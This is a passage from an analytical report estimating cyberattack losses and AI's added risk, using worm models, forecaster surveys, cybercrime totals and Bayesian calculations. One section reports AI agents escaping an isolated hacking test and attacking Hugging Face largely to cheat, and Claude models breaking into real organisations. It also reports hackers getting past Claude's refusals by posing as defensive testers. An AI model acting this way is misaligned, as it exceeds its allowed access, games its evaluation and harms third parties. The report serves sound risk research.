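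Even when estimates of what cyber espionage costs exist, they are incomplete. A US government review put the cost of the Office of Personnel Management breach at $760 million, which excludes the geopolitical harm.

Because of these omissions, the recorded rate of billion-dollar attacks is probably too low. If half of the billion-dollar attacks since 2009 never received a loss estimate, the true rate would be about one a year instead of one every two years. The count of $100 billion attacks would hardly change, because economists and governments would notice a loss of that size even if they disagreed about the amount.

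### AI-related incidents in 2025 and 2026

The number of elite exploits in use may be an early sign of change. Halstead and Righetti use this term for exploits that need no action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control and work on software with more than 10 million users. They had an AI model sort through 287 previously unknown flaws that Google's Project Zero had recorded in real attacks. It identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024, about one a year, and five in 2025.

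If each of the nine had been equally likely to appear in any of the six years, the chance of five or more appearing in 2025 would be about 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the rise. But investigators may have become better at finding such exploits, and nobody has independently checked the model's sorting. There is also little reason to attribute the rise to AI, because the known developers were mostly states and companies that sell spyware to them, and leading AI models were still weak at writing exploits in 2025. Most of the five were used to spy on phones, and one let hackers break into organisations' Microsoft SharePoint servers. Halstead and Righetti give no cost for any of them.

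AI's role in the 2026 break-ins is much clearer. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, largely to find a way to cheat. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited.

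Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had internet access by mistake and broke into real organisations, using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later disclosed a fourth. The table combines the companies' accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

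| Models | What they reached or damaged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models, at Hugging Face | Some internal datasets and many credentials; full control of at least one server; no sign of tampering with public models |
| OpenAI models, at OpenAI | An outage in an internal software service; administrator access to a research cluster; no effect on customer data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bulk download of one company's user data, and some deleted records |
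| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package, public for about an hour, which 15 systems ran; a security company's credentials and database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's application and cloud account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties |

None of these accounts gives a monetary figure for the harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire investigators. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That delay may have been expensive, but it would probably not be recorded in a loss catalogue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

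These incidents caused little known harm, but they matter more for what they show about how often attacks can happen. In all the attacks counted earlier, someone wanted to break in, so the number of attempts depended on how many capable people had a motive. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The incidents also suggest that many intrusions go unnoticed, because the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

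Criminals and states have used AI too. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* describes a case Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which hackers used Claude to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. In the same report, Anthropic found that North Koreans had used Claude to get remote jobs. At about the same time, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, but this turned out to be a university prototype. Anthropic attributed another campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who told Claude that it was doing defensive testing and split their work into harmless-looking tasks. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* notes that Anthropic did not name the targets or say what data the hackers might have taken, so outsiders cannot estimate the loss.

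More people are likely to get such tools. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) thought that models anyone can download and modify would be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face within months.

Yearly loss figures cannot yet show whether AI has made cybercrime more costly. The number of American insurance claims rose in 2025, but claims grew larger at one big insurer and smaller at another. Those figures predate the big improvement in AI hacking during 2026, and insurers had received few claims from the PHP flaws by early November. Totals for 2026 will not be available until 2027, and many of the incidents may not appear in loss databases until years later.

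### Three views from 2025

Transformer asked several experts in 2025 whether AI could soon enable catastrophic cyberattacks. John Halstead was relaxed, partly because the base rate of damage "just doesn't seem all that big". Even NotPetya cost only about $10 billion, and he put the usual cost of very large attacks in the hundreds of millions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier also wasn't worried yet. Early attempts to use AI to break into a network produced poor results, and he expected defenders to gain more in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objected that nobody had used such models before, so there was no database of past harm and people might feel safer than they were.

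Halstead's view of the losses has held up so far, since no AI-related incident described above has a known cost anywhere near $1 billion. Ordinary attacks have reached that level about once every two years since 2009, slightly more often than he said. His view of AI's abilities has changed more. He thought that breaking into the most secure systems was "very close to AGI" (AI that matches humans at most tasks). The Hugging Face attack did not test that claim directly, but in 2026 he and Righetti wrote that their survey's forecasts of AI exploit development now looked conservative.

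Schneier's description of AI's hacking results was out of date within a year. His prediction about defenders is still unsettled, and Hugging Face's experience provides evidence for and against it. The company used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company had to use an openly available model instead.

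Véliz was right that past losses gave no warning of the Hugging Face attack, but Epoch AI argues that expert assessments and hacking tests had already led people to expect the capability it showed. Véliz's objection is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based only on past losses, but it doesn't support any particular higher estimate.

### How much a quiet year should count

Bayes' rule shows how much a year without a catastrophic cyberattack should change anyone's view of the risk from AI. If 2027 is such a year, some people will conclude that the fears about AI were exaggerated.

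Halstead and Righetti put the base rate of data-damaging worms that cost at least $1 billion at about 13% a year. Suppose that AI has either left this unchanged or tripled it to 39%, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. A quiet year has an 87% chance of happening if the rate is unchanged and a 61% chance if it has tripled. After one quiet year,

*chance that the rate has tripled = (0.5 × 0.61) ÷ (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.87) = 41%*

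The chance has fallen only from 50% to 41%. The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks of any kind, using the earlier rates of one attack every 17 years at $10 billion and one every 170 years at $100 billion.

| Event | Chance that the rate has tripled, after one quiet year | After five quiet years | If an attack happens in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm costing $1 billion or more | 41% | 14% | 75% |
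| Attack costing $10 billion or more | 47% | 34% | 75% |
| Attack costing $100 billion or more | 49.7% | 49% | 75% |

Five years without a $100 billion cyberattack would barely support the claim that AI had left the danger unchanged, though a single attack of that size would be strong evidence against it.

The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who was 80% sure that the rate had tripled would still be 74% sure after a year without a billion-dollar worm. Someone who started at even odds would lower their forecast of such a worm in the following year only from 26% to 24%. An analyst who ignored AI and added the quiet year to the historical average would forecast about 12%.

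A quiet 2026 would be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest. When Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, so few potential attackers had access to its full abilities. If attackers have had such abilities for only three months, and no billion-dollar worm has appeared in that time, someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the rate had tripled would lower that estimate only to 48%.

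Smaller, more frequent events would reveal a change much sooner than catastrophes would. If one kind of break-in normally happened 100 times a year, a threefold rise would mean about 25 in a month instead of eight, and investigators who counted them consistently could notice it almost at once. Counts of elite exploits and minor intrusions are therefore more informative in the short run than the absence of a catastrophe. Estimating expected damage from these counts still requires a model of what attackers would do with the new ability.

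## Modelling what AI adds: the case of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti's GovAI study is the fullest published attempt to work out what attackers would do with a new AI capability and how much damage would follow. It covers one path to harm, in which AI helps people write elite exploits and some of those people use the exploits to build a worm that damages data. Halstead and Righetti estimated the yearly damage from such worms with and without AI's help, and asked outside experts and forecasters to do the same.

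### Why they chose worms

WannaCry and NotPetya cost billions of dollars, and worse versions could have cost far more. Halstead and Righetti think that many people would release such a worm if they could, and that the main thing stopping them is the lack of one narrow skill.

The model leaves out other kinds of attack for several reasons. Worms that only flood networks with traffic do less lasting damage, because nobody has to restore lost data. Attacks on machinery take much more than clever software. The whole Stuxnet operation, including the spying and the replica centrifuges, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The model also leaves out espionage, because its harm is hard to price. Spies and thieves want elite exploits too, so the model captures only part of the damage this AI capability could do.

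Each property that defines an elite exploit is useful to a worm. The exploit requires no action from the victim, so the worm can spread without waiting for someone to open a file. It gives administrator-level control or higher, which lets the worm copy itself and destroy backups and system files as well as documents. The affected software also has more than 10 million users, so the worm has plenty of targets.

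### The evidence that elite exploits are the bottleneck

The leak of the National Security Agency's hacking tools in April 2017 was an accidental test of what happens when attackers get better exploits. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak and NotPetya about ten weeks after it, and they are the only major worms since 2009. Within about a month of the leak, an unknown developer also built a worm called EternalRocks from seven of the tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down once the press noticed. Before the leak, Russia and North Korea may have lacked exploits this good, or they may have had some and not wanted to waste them on a worm. Either way, such exploits were scarce even for states.

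They are also expensive to make. The agency's analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, the exploit behind both worms. The size of the team is not public, so Halstead and Righetti tried one, three and five people, each with a salary of $130,000 and 40% overhead. For the largest team,

*5 people × 1 year × $130,000 × 1.4 = $910,000*

and for one person the cost is $182,000. An OC2 attacker, a lone professional, has at most $10,000 for an operation. By comparison, the destructive part of a worm like WannaCry sells for about $1,000.

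Market prices are higher still. Software makers pay $100,000 to $1 million for the most powerful exploits against a single device or system. Brokers who resell to governments offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and spyware companies charge $100,000 to $800,000 for each phone they infect. These prices reflect what buyers will pay, so they are upper limits on the cost of development. They are more persuasive as evidence that few OC2 hackers can write elite exploits. There are tens of thousands of these hackers, and if many of them could write such exploits, they would sell them and the price would collapse.

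The known developers are consistent with this. None of the nine elite exploits counted from 2020 to 2025 came from an ordinary lone hacker, although a team led by a prize-winning security researcher found the flaws behind one. The count includes only exploits caught in use, but a criminal's use of one in a destructive worm would have been hard to miss.

The rest of the work is easier but not trivial. Anyone could download the leaked tools in 2017, and many computers still lacked Microsoft's fix, yet no lone hacker managed a worm as damaging as WannaCry. North Korea built WannaCry, but its code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti estimate that building it took 3 to 25 person-months, even with the exploit available. An AI model that could only write elite exploits would therefore still leave lone hackers with an obstacle. Such a model is unlikely, though, because both tasks depend on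 general coding ability.

It is less clear that a worm needs an elite exploit. Of the 17 large worms on the authors' list, four damaged data directly, and two of those, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, spread through email attachments. Better email filters have made that harder, but a worm might combine many weaker exploits, spread through popular websites, or use AI to change its methods as it goes. The authors leave these possibilities out of their model, but acknowledge that AI might make some of them practical before it can write elite exploits.

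### The parts of the model

The model sorts attackers by the highest of RAND's levels they can reach, and uses three estimates for each level:

- *Willingness* is the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a data-damaging worm in a given year if able to.
- *Capability* is the chance that attackers at that level could write an elite exploit, times the chance that they could do the rest of the work, given a year of effort.
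- *Damage* is what the worm would cost. The authors argue for $10 billion to $150 billion, though they lower the bottom of the range to $1 billion when they apply the model to the survey answers.

Willingness times capability gives *p*, the yearly chance of an attack from that level. The levels then combine as

*chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)*

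and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected damage per year. It covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm would change the odds of another. It might frighten people into fixing their systems, or it might inspire imitators.

The estimates in the table assume no further progress in AI. Each cell lists the authors' figure, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

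| Level | Willing to release a worm | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyist | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| OC2, lone professional | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
| OC3, criminal or terrorist group | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| OC4, capable state | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| OC5, most capable states | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

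Everyone agrees that almost no lone hackers can release a worm, but that there are so many lone hackers that somebody almost certainly would if they could.

The disagreement is over who else would release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti put the chance for OC3 groups at only 4%, because criminal gangs have avoided attacks so destructive that governments would come after them. The median superforecaster's 90% could still be reasonable, since there are hundreds of these groups, some of them terrorists, and only one has to be willing. Halstead and Righetti think North Korea has little financial incentive to release another worm, since WannaCry's payment addresses received about $250,000, while a targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million. Their 3% for the most capable states is close to the historical rate of one case, NotPetya, in 26 years. A separate calculation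 based on the chance of war gives a lower risk of about 0.1% to 2% a year. It uses forecasting platforms' estimates of a 0.4% to 4% yearly chance of war between such states, and assumes that 20% to 50% of those wars would include a worm.

### One row by hand

For the most capable states, the authors' figures give

*3% willing × 95% able to write the exploit × 100% able to do the rest = 2.85% per year*

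A worm at the geometric midpoint of the $10 billion to $150 billion range would cost about $39 billion. The expected damage from this row is therefore 2.85% of $39 billion, or about $1.1 billion a year. The next table shows the first step for every level.

| Level | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OC2 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.03% |
| OC3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
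| OC4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| OC5 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

These figures are products of medians, so they only approximate the published results, which come from simulations that draw each estimate from a range, but they are still a useful check. Historically, the rate of data-damaging worms that cost at least $1 billion is about 13% a year. The experts' medians imply roughly three times that rate, and the authors' figures imply about a third of it. However, a worm in the authors' model costs at least $10 billion, and NotPetya is the only one that may have cost that much.

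AI changes the OC2 row most. If 25% of lone professionals could write elite exploits and nothing else changed, the authors' figures would give

*85% × 25% × 8% = 1.7% per year*

or about $0.7 billion in expected damage. If AI also did the rest of the work for them, the 8% would become 100%, the chance of an attack would rise to 21%, and the expected damage would be about $8 billion. So whether AI can also build the worm matters about as much as any other assumption in the model.

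The model uses the number of attackers only to estimate whether any are willing, and Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight that it should probably have been a separate part of the model. Suppose there are 10,000 OC2 hackers and AI lets 2,500 of them write elite exploits. If 8% of those people could do the rest of the work, 200 people could build a worm. The model instead treats everyone at a level as equally able, so its 8% is the chance that all of them can do the rest, with a 92% chance that none can. The chance that a group of 200 capable people includes someone willing is 2% if one hacker in 10,000 is willing, and 87% if one in 100 is. An estimate that "at least one" of 10,000 is willing doesn't distinguish between these cases.

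### Who answered the survey

The authors ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts took part. Respondents read a 16-page version of the study that left out the authors' own estimates.

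Respondents then had to imagine a test result called Elite Exploit Uplift. In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

The expert medians in the table above rest on a very small sample, the four experts in the second wave, so one person's change of mind could move them a lot. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents did not discuss their answers. Nobody can ever score most of the forecasts, because they assume a test result that did not happen.

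Individual answers also varied widely. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, and several others put it above 50%. Halstead and Righetti are somewhat reassured that their own totals, the experts' and the superforecasters' usually fall within a factor of ten of each other. The agreement is less reassuring because Halstead and Righetti had moved their own estimates towards the survey's where the evidence was unclear, mainly on the abilities of OC3 and OC4 attackers. The groups also reach similar totals for different reasons. Before any uplift, the experts' answers put most of the danger with the most capable states, while the superforecasters' put most of it with criminal groups and second-rank states. A safeguard that stopped criminals would therefore look valuable on the superforecasters' answers but nearly useless on the experts'.

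### How much damage the uplift would add

By the model's estimates, the uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. The upper ends of the 90% ranges behind these estimates are 10 to 100 times the lower ends.

Respondents in the first wave also gave overall judgements without using the model. Halstead and Righetti summarise these as a threefold rise in the chance of a $10 billion worm and a two- to fivefold rise in total damage.

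| Median forecast for 2026 | Without uplift | With uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

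The forecasts of a $10 billion worm without AI uplift are believable. The superforecasters' median is close to the historical rate of one such worm in 17 years, or about 6% a year, and the experts' median is about twice as high.

The forecasts of total damage are much harder to accept. Data-damaging worms have cost about $1 billion a year since 2009. Respondents expected at least ten times as much even without any uplift, a baseline Halstead and Righetti call implausible. A likely cause is the probability respondents gave to extreme damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. Taking $3.2 trillion as the middle of that range, this answer alone adds $3.2 billion to expected annual damage, almost a third of the $10 billion total. Yet Halstead and Righetti's upper limit for one worm is $150 billion. People find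 it hard to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, and here that difference changes the forecast by almost $3 billion a year.

Respondents' ratios may be more reliable than their dollar amounts. If a respondent overestimated damage tenfold both with and without the uplift, the error would cancel out of the ratio but would inflate the added damage tenfold. Respondents' totals imply that the uplift adds $23 billion to $52 billion a year, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion in the model. A developer who wants a dollar figure should therefore use the model's range, and only as a rough guide.

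### What safeguards and a head start would do

Respondents compared unrestricted release with two other policies. In the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, blocks attempts to bypass the refusals, and secures the model's files against theft by most individual hackers. In the second, the public version has the same protections for four months while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers use a version without refusals to find and fix flaws. The developer then lets anyone download the unrestricted model.

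The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a $10 billion worm would be less likely under either policy than under unrestricted release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less likely, and some expected little effect. They thought refusals would mostly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, who gain most from the uplift. More capable groups could get past the refusals, or steal the model and sell exploits to others.

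Many doubted that four months was long enough for defenders. After defenders find a flaw and write a fix, users still have to install it. In 2021, when hackers were already attacking Microsoft Exchange email servers, owners fixed more than 92% of the servers within 23 days. Older data on ordinary software suggest that half of users took about 100 days to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now do so within two weeks to three months. At the slow end of that range, defenders would have one month of their four to find the flaws and write the fixes.

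Because of this delay, the authors also expect the danger to be greatest soon after a powerful model's release. AI can speed up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing fixes, but it does less to speed up installing those fixes. Over a longer period, defenders might gain the advantage, because they can use the same models to check software before selling it.

### Whether AI has reached the bar

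The survey's forecasts soon became outdated. The study gives the median expert's date for Elite Exploit Uplift as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the median superforecaster's as 2029 or 2030. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 for the same flaws. In another test, it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, and it finished the first one 31 minutes after the fix came out.

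Halstead and Righetti did not think these results met their condition. The exploit that came closest needed no action by the victim and gave the attacker full control, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system with too few users to qualify. Expert teams with large computing budgets ran the tests, whereas the condition is about moderately skilled people working alone. Anthropic had also initially limited access to Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti still found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet the condition.

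Later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, make that even harder to rule out. Neither attack was an elite exploit by this definition, because a browser attack normally needs the victim to visit a web page and the operating system attack began from a user's account. But the gap between these attacks and an elite exploit is now small, and lone hackers may be limited more by access to the models than by the models' ability, at least until downloadable models become as capable.

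The PHP flaws of October 2026 partly tested the bottleneck, because they too needed no action by the victim and affected very widely used software. There were few early insurance claims, which fits the evidence from 2017 that a powerful exploit does not automatically lead to a destructive worm.

Differences between servers hindered the PHP attacks, but they would give less protection against a worm that could adapt to each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses AI agents, running on freely downloadable models, to tailor its attack to each target. According to Scientific American, the prototype ran in an isolated virtual environment, so it doesn't show how far such a worm would spread on the internet. Running an AI model also takes far more computing power than copying a small program, which might slow the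 worm down and give defenders time to react. But a worm like this could use a different weakness on each machine, so it would not need an elite exploit. A developer who tested only for elite exploits could therefore miss a model capable of running such a worm.

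## Modelling what AI adds: everyday crime and organised attacks

Attacks that cost at least $1 billion each have together cost an average of less than $2 billion a year since 2009. Most of the harm from cyberattacks comes from fraud, theft and extortion too small to count as catastrophes. A GovAI study puts the total at about $500 billion a year. If AI increased that total by 2%, it would add $10 billion a year, which equals the top of Halstead and Righetti's range for worms.

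### Where the $500 billion comes from

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates, then builds its own by adding about $200 billion in losses to businesses and public bodies, $200 billion in losses to individuals, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, published in 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% of them had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered harm from it, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The worst incident of the year cost these victims £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is

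*43% × 16% × £8,260 = £568, or about $730 per business*

Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to cover the year's other incidents, by the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to bring in the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's:

*$730 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 = about $180 billion*

Lukosiute and colleagues round this to $200 billion. The factor of three is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. Businesses that noticed any attack faced roughly 20 a year. The total would be about $60 billion if only the worst one did harm, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 were as bad as the worst. The researchers expect the true total to be nearer the low end, because a few incidents usually account for most of the cost. The survey also has cost figures from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so one very large company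 could change the average considerably.

The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which asked about six kinds of crime, including extortion, card fraud and goods that never arrived. Such surveys include victims who never reported the crime. For defence, market-research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion and assume that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business figure already includes. They add the other half to the total, so it can't serve as an independent check on the surveys.

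The whole estimate has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and most lost business, so it would miss most of the cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

### Reported losses and trillion-dollar figures

The FBI's count is about 30 times smaller. Its complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, mostly from Americans. A former head of the centre said that only 10% to 12% of American victims reported in 2016, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. If one victim in ten reports, then

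*$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = about $630 billion*

If nine in ten victims report their losses, the result is $70 billion. The true multiplier is probably below ten, because people who lose a lot are more likely to report it. The FBI's figure also covers mainly victims' direct losses. The comparable part of GovAI's estimate is about $275 billion, well inside the $70–630 billion range, so the two sources are compatible.

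Commercial figures are much higher. The security company eSentire put the cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion, 19 times GovAI's estimate, but published no method. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, an online forum post, reports a failed attempt to trace how such numbers were calculated, and notes that the world produces only about $100 trillion a year.

A 2018 RAND report did publish its methods, and its three models gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that these totals describe potential rather than actual destruction. The second model treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third assumes that all companies in an industry lose the same share of revenue as those whose incidents were serious enough to enter Advisen's database. GovAI's estimate is a better base because anyone can inspect and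 change each step, but it is accurate only to within about a factor of five.

### One attack route, worked through

Anterola and colleagues take the $500 billion and divide it among ten attack routes, from mass phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to the compromise of systems on a national scale. For each route they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. Before AI, their figures for ransomware that takes over a large company's network are

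*50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion per year*

They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that these would succeed 60% of the time:

*5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion per year*

The 60% comes from a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten tries. With only ten tries, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%, which gives a range of $5 billion to $18 billion around the $12 billion figure. The success rate also depends on how much computing power the testers allow, and models were still improving at the highest limit tested. Every model starts with the same access to the network, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model could break into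 a real company on its own.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate this probability by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, from getting in to doing the damage:

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084*

That would cut the added harm from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap as an open problem and use the range result. They also apply the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, which lowers the estimate. If existing attackers used the model as well, 60% of all 55,000 attempts would succeed and the harm would be $132 billion, or $32 billion more than before AI. The same route can yield $1.7 billion, $12 billion or $32 billion, depending on choices that incident data do not settle.

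The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Multiplier for this route | Added harm per year, this route | Added harm per year, all ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $24 billion | $136 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $12 billion | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39 billion |
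| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier combines how many attackers can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use despite the safeguards, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. It then adds an allowance for leaks. Vetting works best against amateurs, who rarely pass identity checks, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer. The multiplier for vetted access is therefore 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for the most capable states.

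On these figures, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues present that as a target for auditors, since nobody has shown that any real vetting scheme achieves it. The multipliers are Anterola and colleagues' own unsourced judgements, yet which kinds of release look acceptable depends largely on them.

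### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The research organisation SaferAI works upwards from the attackers instead of dividing a world total. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected harm is the number of attackers times attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. The figures for ransomware against small companies, before AI, are

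*10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million per year*

Anterola and colleagues assign $55 billion a year to ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, more than 500 times the figure in SaferAI's scenario. SaferAI's scenario is narrower, since it covers one class of criminal group using one way in, but the gap also reflects the models' different starting points. Anterola and colleagues start with a world total and allocate it, while SaferAI starts with a count of known groups.

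SaferAI calculates the probability of success by splitting the attack into steps. It starts from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 things attackers try to achieve, such as gaining entry or moving through a network, and keeps only those the attack requires. The attacker must succeed at every step, so SaferAI multiplies the probabilities together. AI therefore makes the most difference at the hardest steps. Raising one step from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the overall chance by 80%, while raising another from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 11%.

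To connect these steps to AI, SaferAI used two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI told its experts the hardest problem that a hypothetical model could solve, and asked what each number in the scenario would then become. The experts gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part.

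Each scenario required 50 estimates from every expert, so the nine human experts covered only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A simulation then drew values from the estimates thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly harm.

With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing rose the most. A model able to solve every test problem would raise the estimates further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a test that only helps estimate the probability of success would miss much of it.

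Several of these results are fragile. Estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but SaferAI thinks this is partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the baseline. In the one scenario that both Claude and human experts assessed, the experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Claude's estimates for the eight scenarios that the experts did not assess may therefore be too low. Neither set of problems tests persuasion, so the biggest increase, in phishing, depends on Claude's guess about that skill.

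SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The tests have also become outdated quickly. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because leading models solved about 93% of its tasks.

### Updating a small Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each link specifies how the probability of one depends on another. New evidence about any variable changes the probabilities of the rest. SaferAI's scenarios are simple Bayesian networks based on test scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes broader networks that also include defences, threat reports and studies of human behaviour.

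The paper's example is about phishing, and its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. It shows how the variables are connected but gives no probabilities. The probabilities in the small network below are therefore invented, except for the click rates, which come from an experiment the paper cites. In that experiment, 12% of people clicked on ordinary phishing messages and 54% clicked on messages that an AI system had researched and tailored to them.

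| Kind of email | Share of phishing emails | Chance of passing the filter | Chance of a click if it arrives | Clicks per 1,000 emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 12% | 9.6 |
| Tailored by AI | 20% | 20% | 54% | 21.6 |

The network predicts about 31 clicks per 1,000 emails. Suppose the company learns that an employee has clicked but does not know who or what wrote the message. The chance that AI tailored it rises from 20% to

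*21.6 ÷ (21.6 + 9.6) = 69%*

Now suppose threat reports show that AI tailors half of all phishing emails. The prediction rises to 60 clicks per 1,000. If the company then installs a filter that stops 97.25% of the AI-tailored messages, the detection rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved in the same experiment, the prediction falls to about 13. That is fewer than at the start even though attackers are using more AI, a result that a model including only attackers could not produce.

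The click rates also show how easy it is to draw the wrong conclusion from a network. Human experts who tailored messages by hand did about as well as the AI system, so the jump from 12% to 54% measures the value of tailoring. AI instead lowers the cost of tailoring messages for thousands of people. The hardest part of the work is turning test results into probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a standard way to do it.

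### What comes from data and what from judgement

| Model | From incidents, surveys and tests | From judgement |
|---|---|---|
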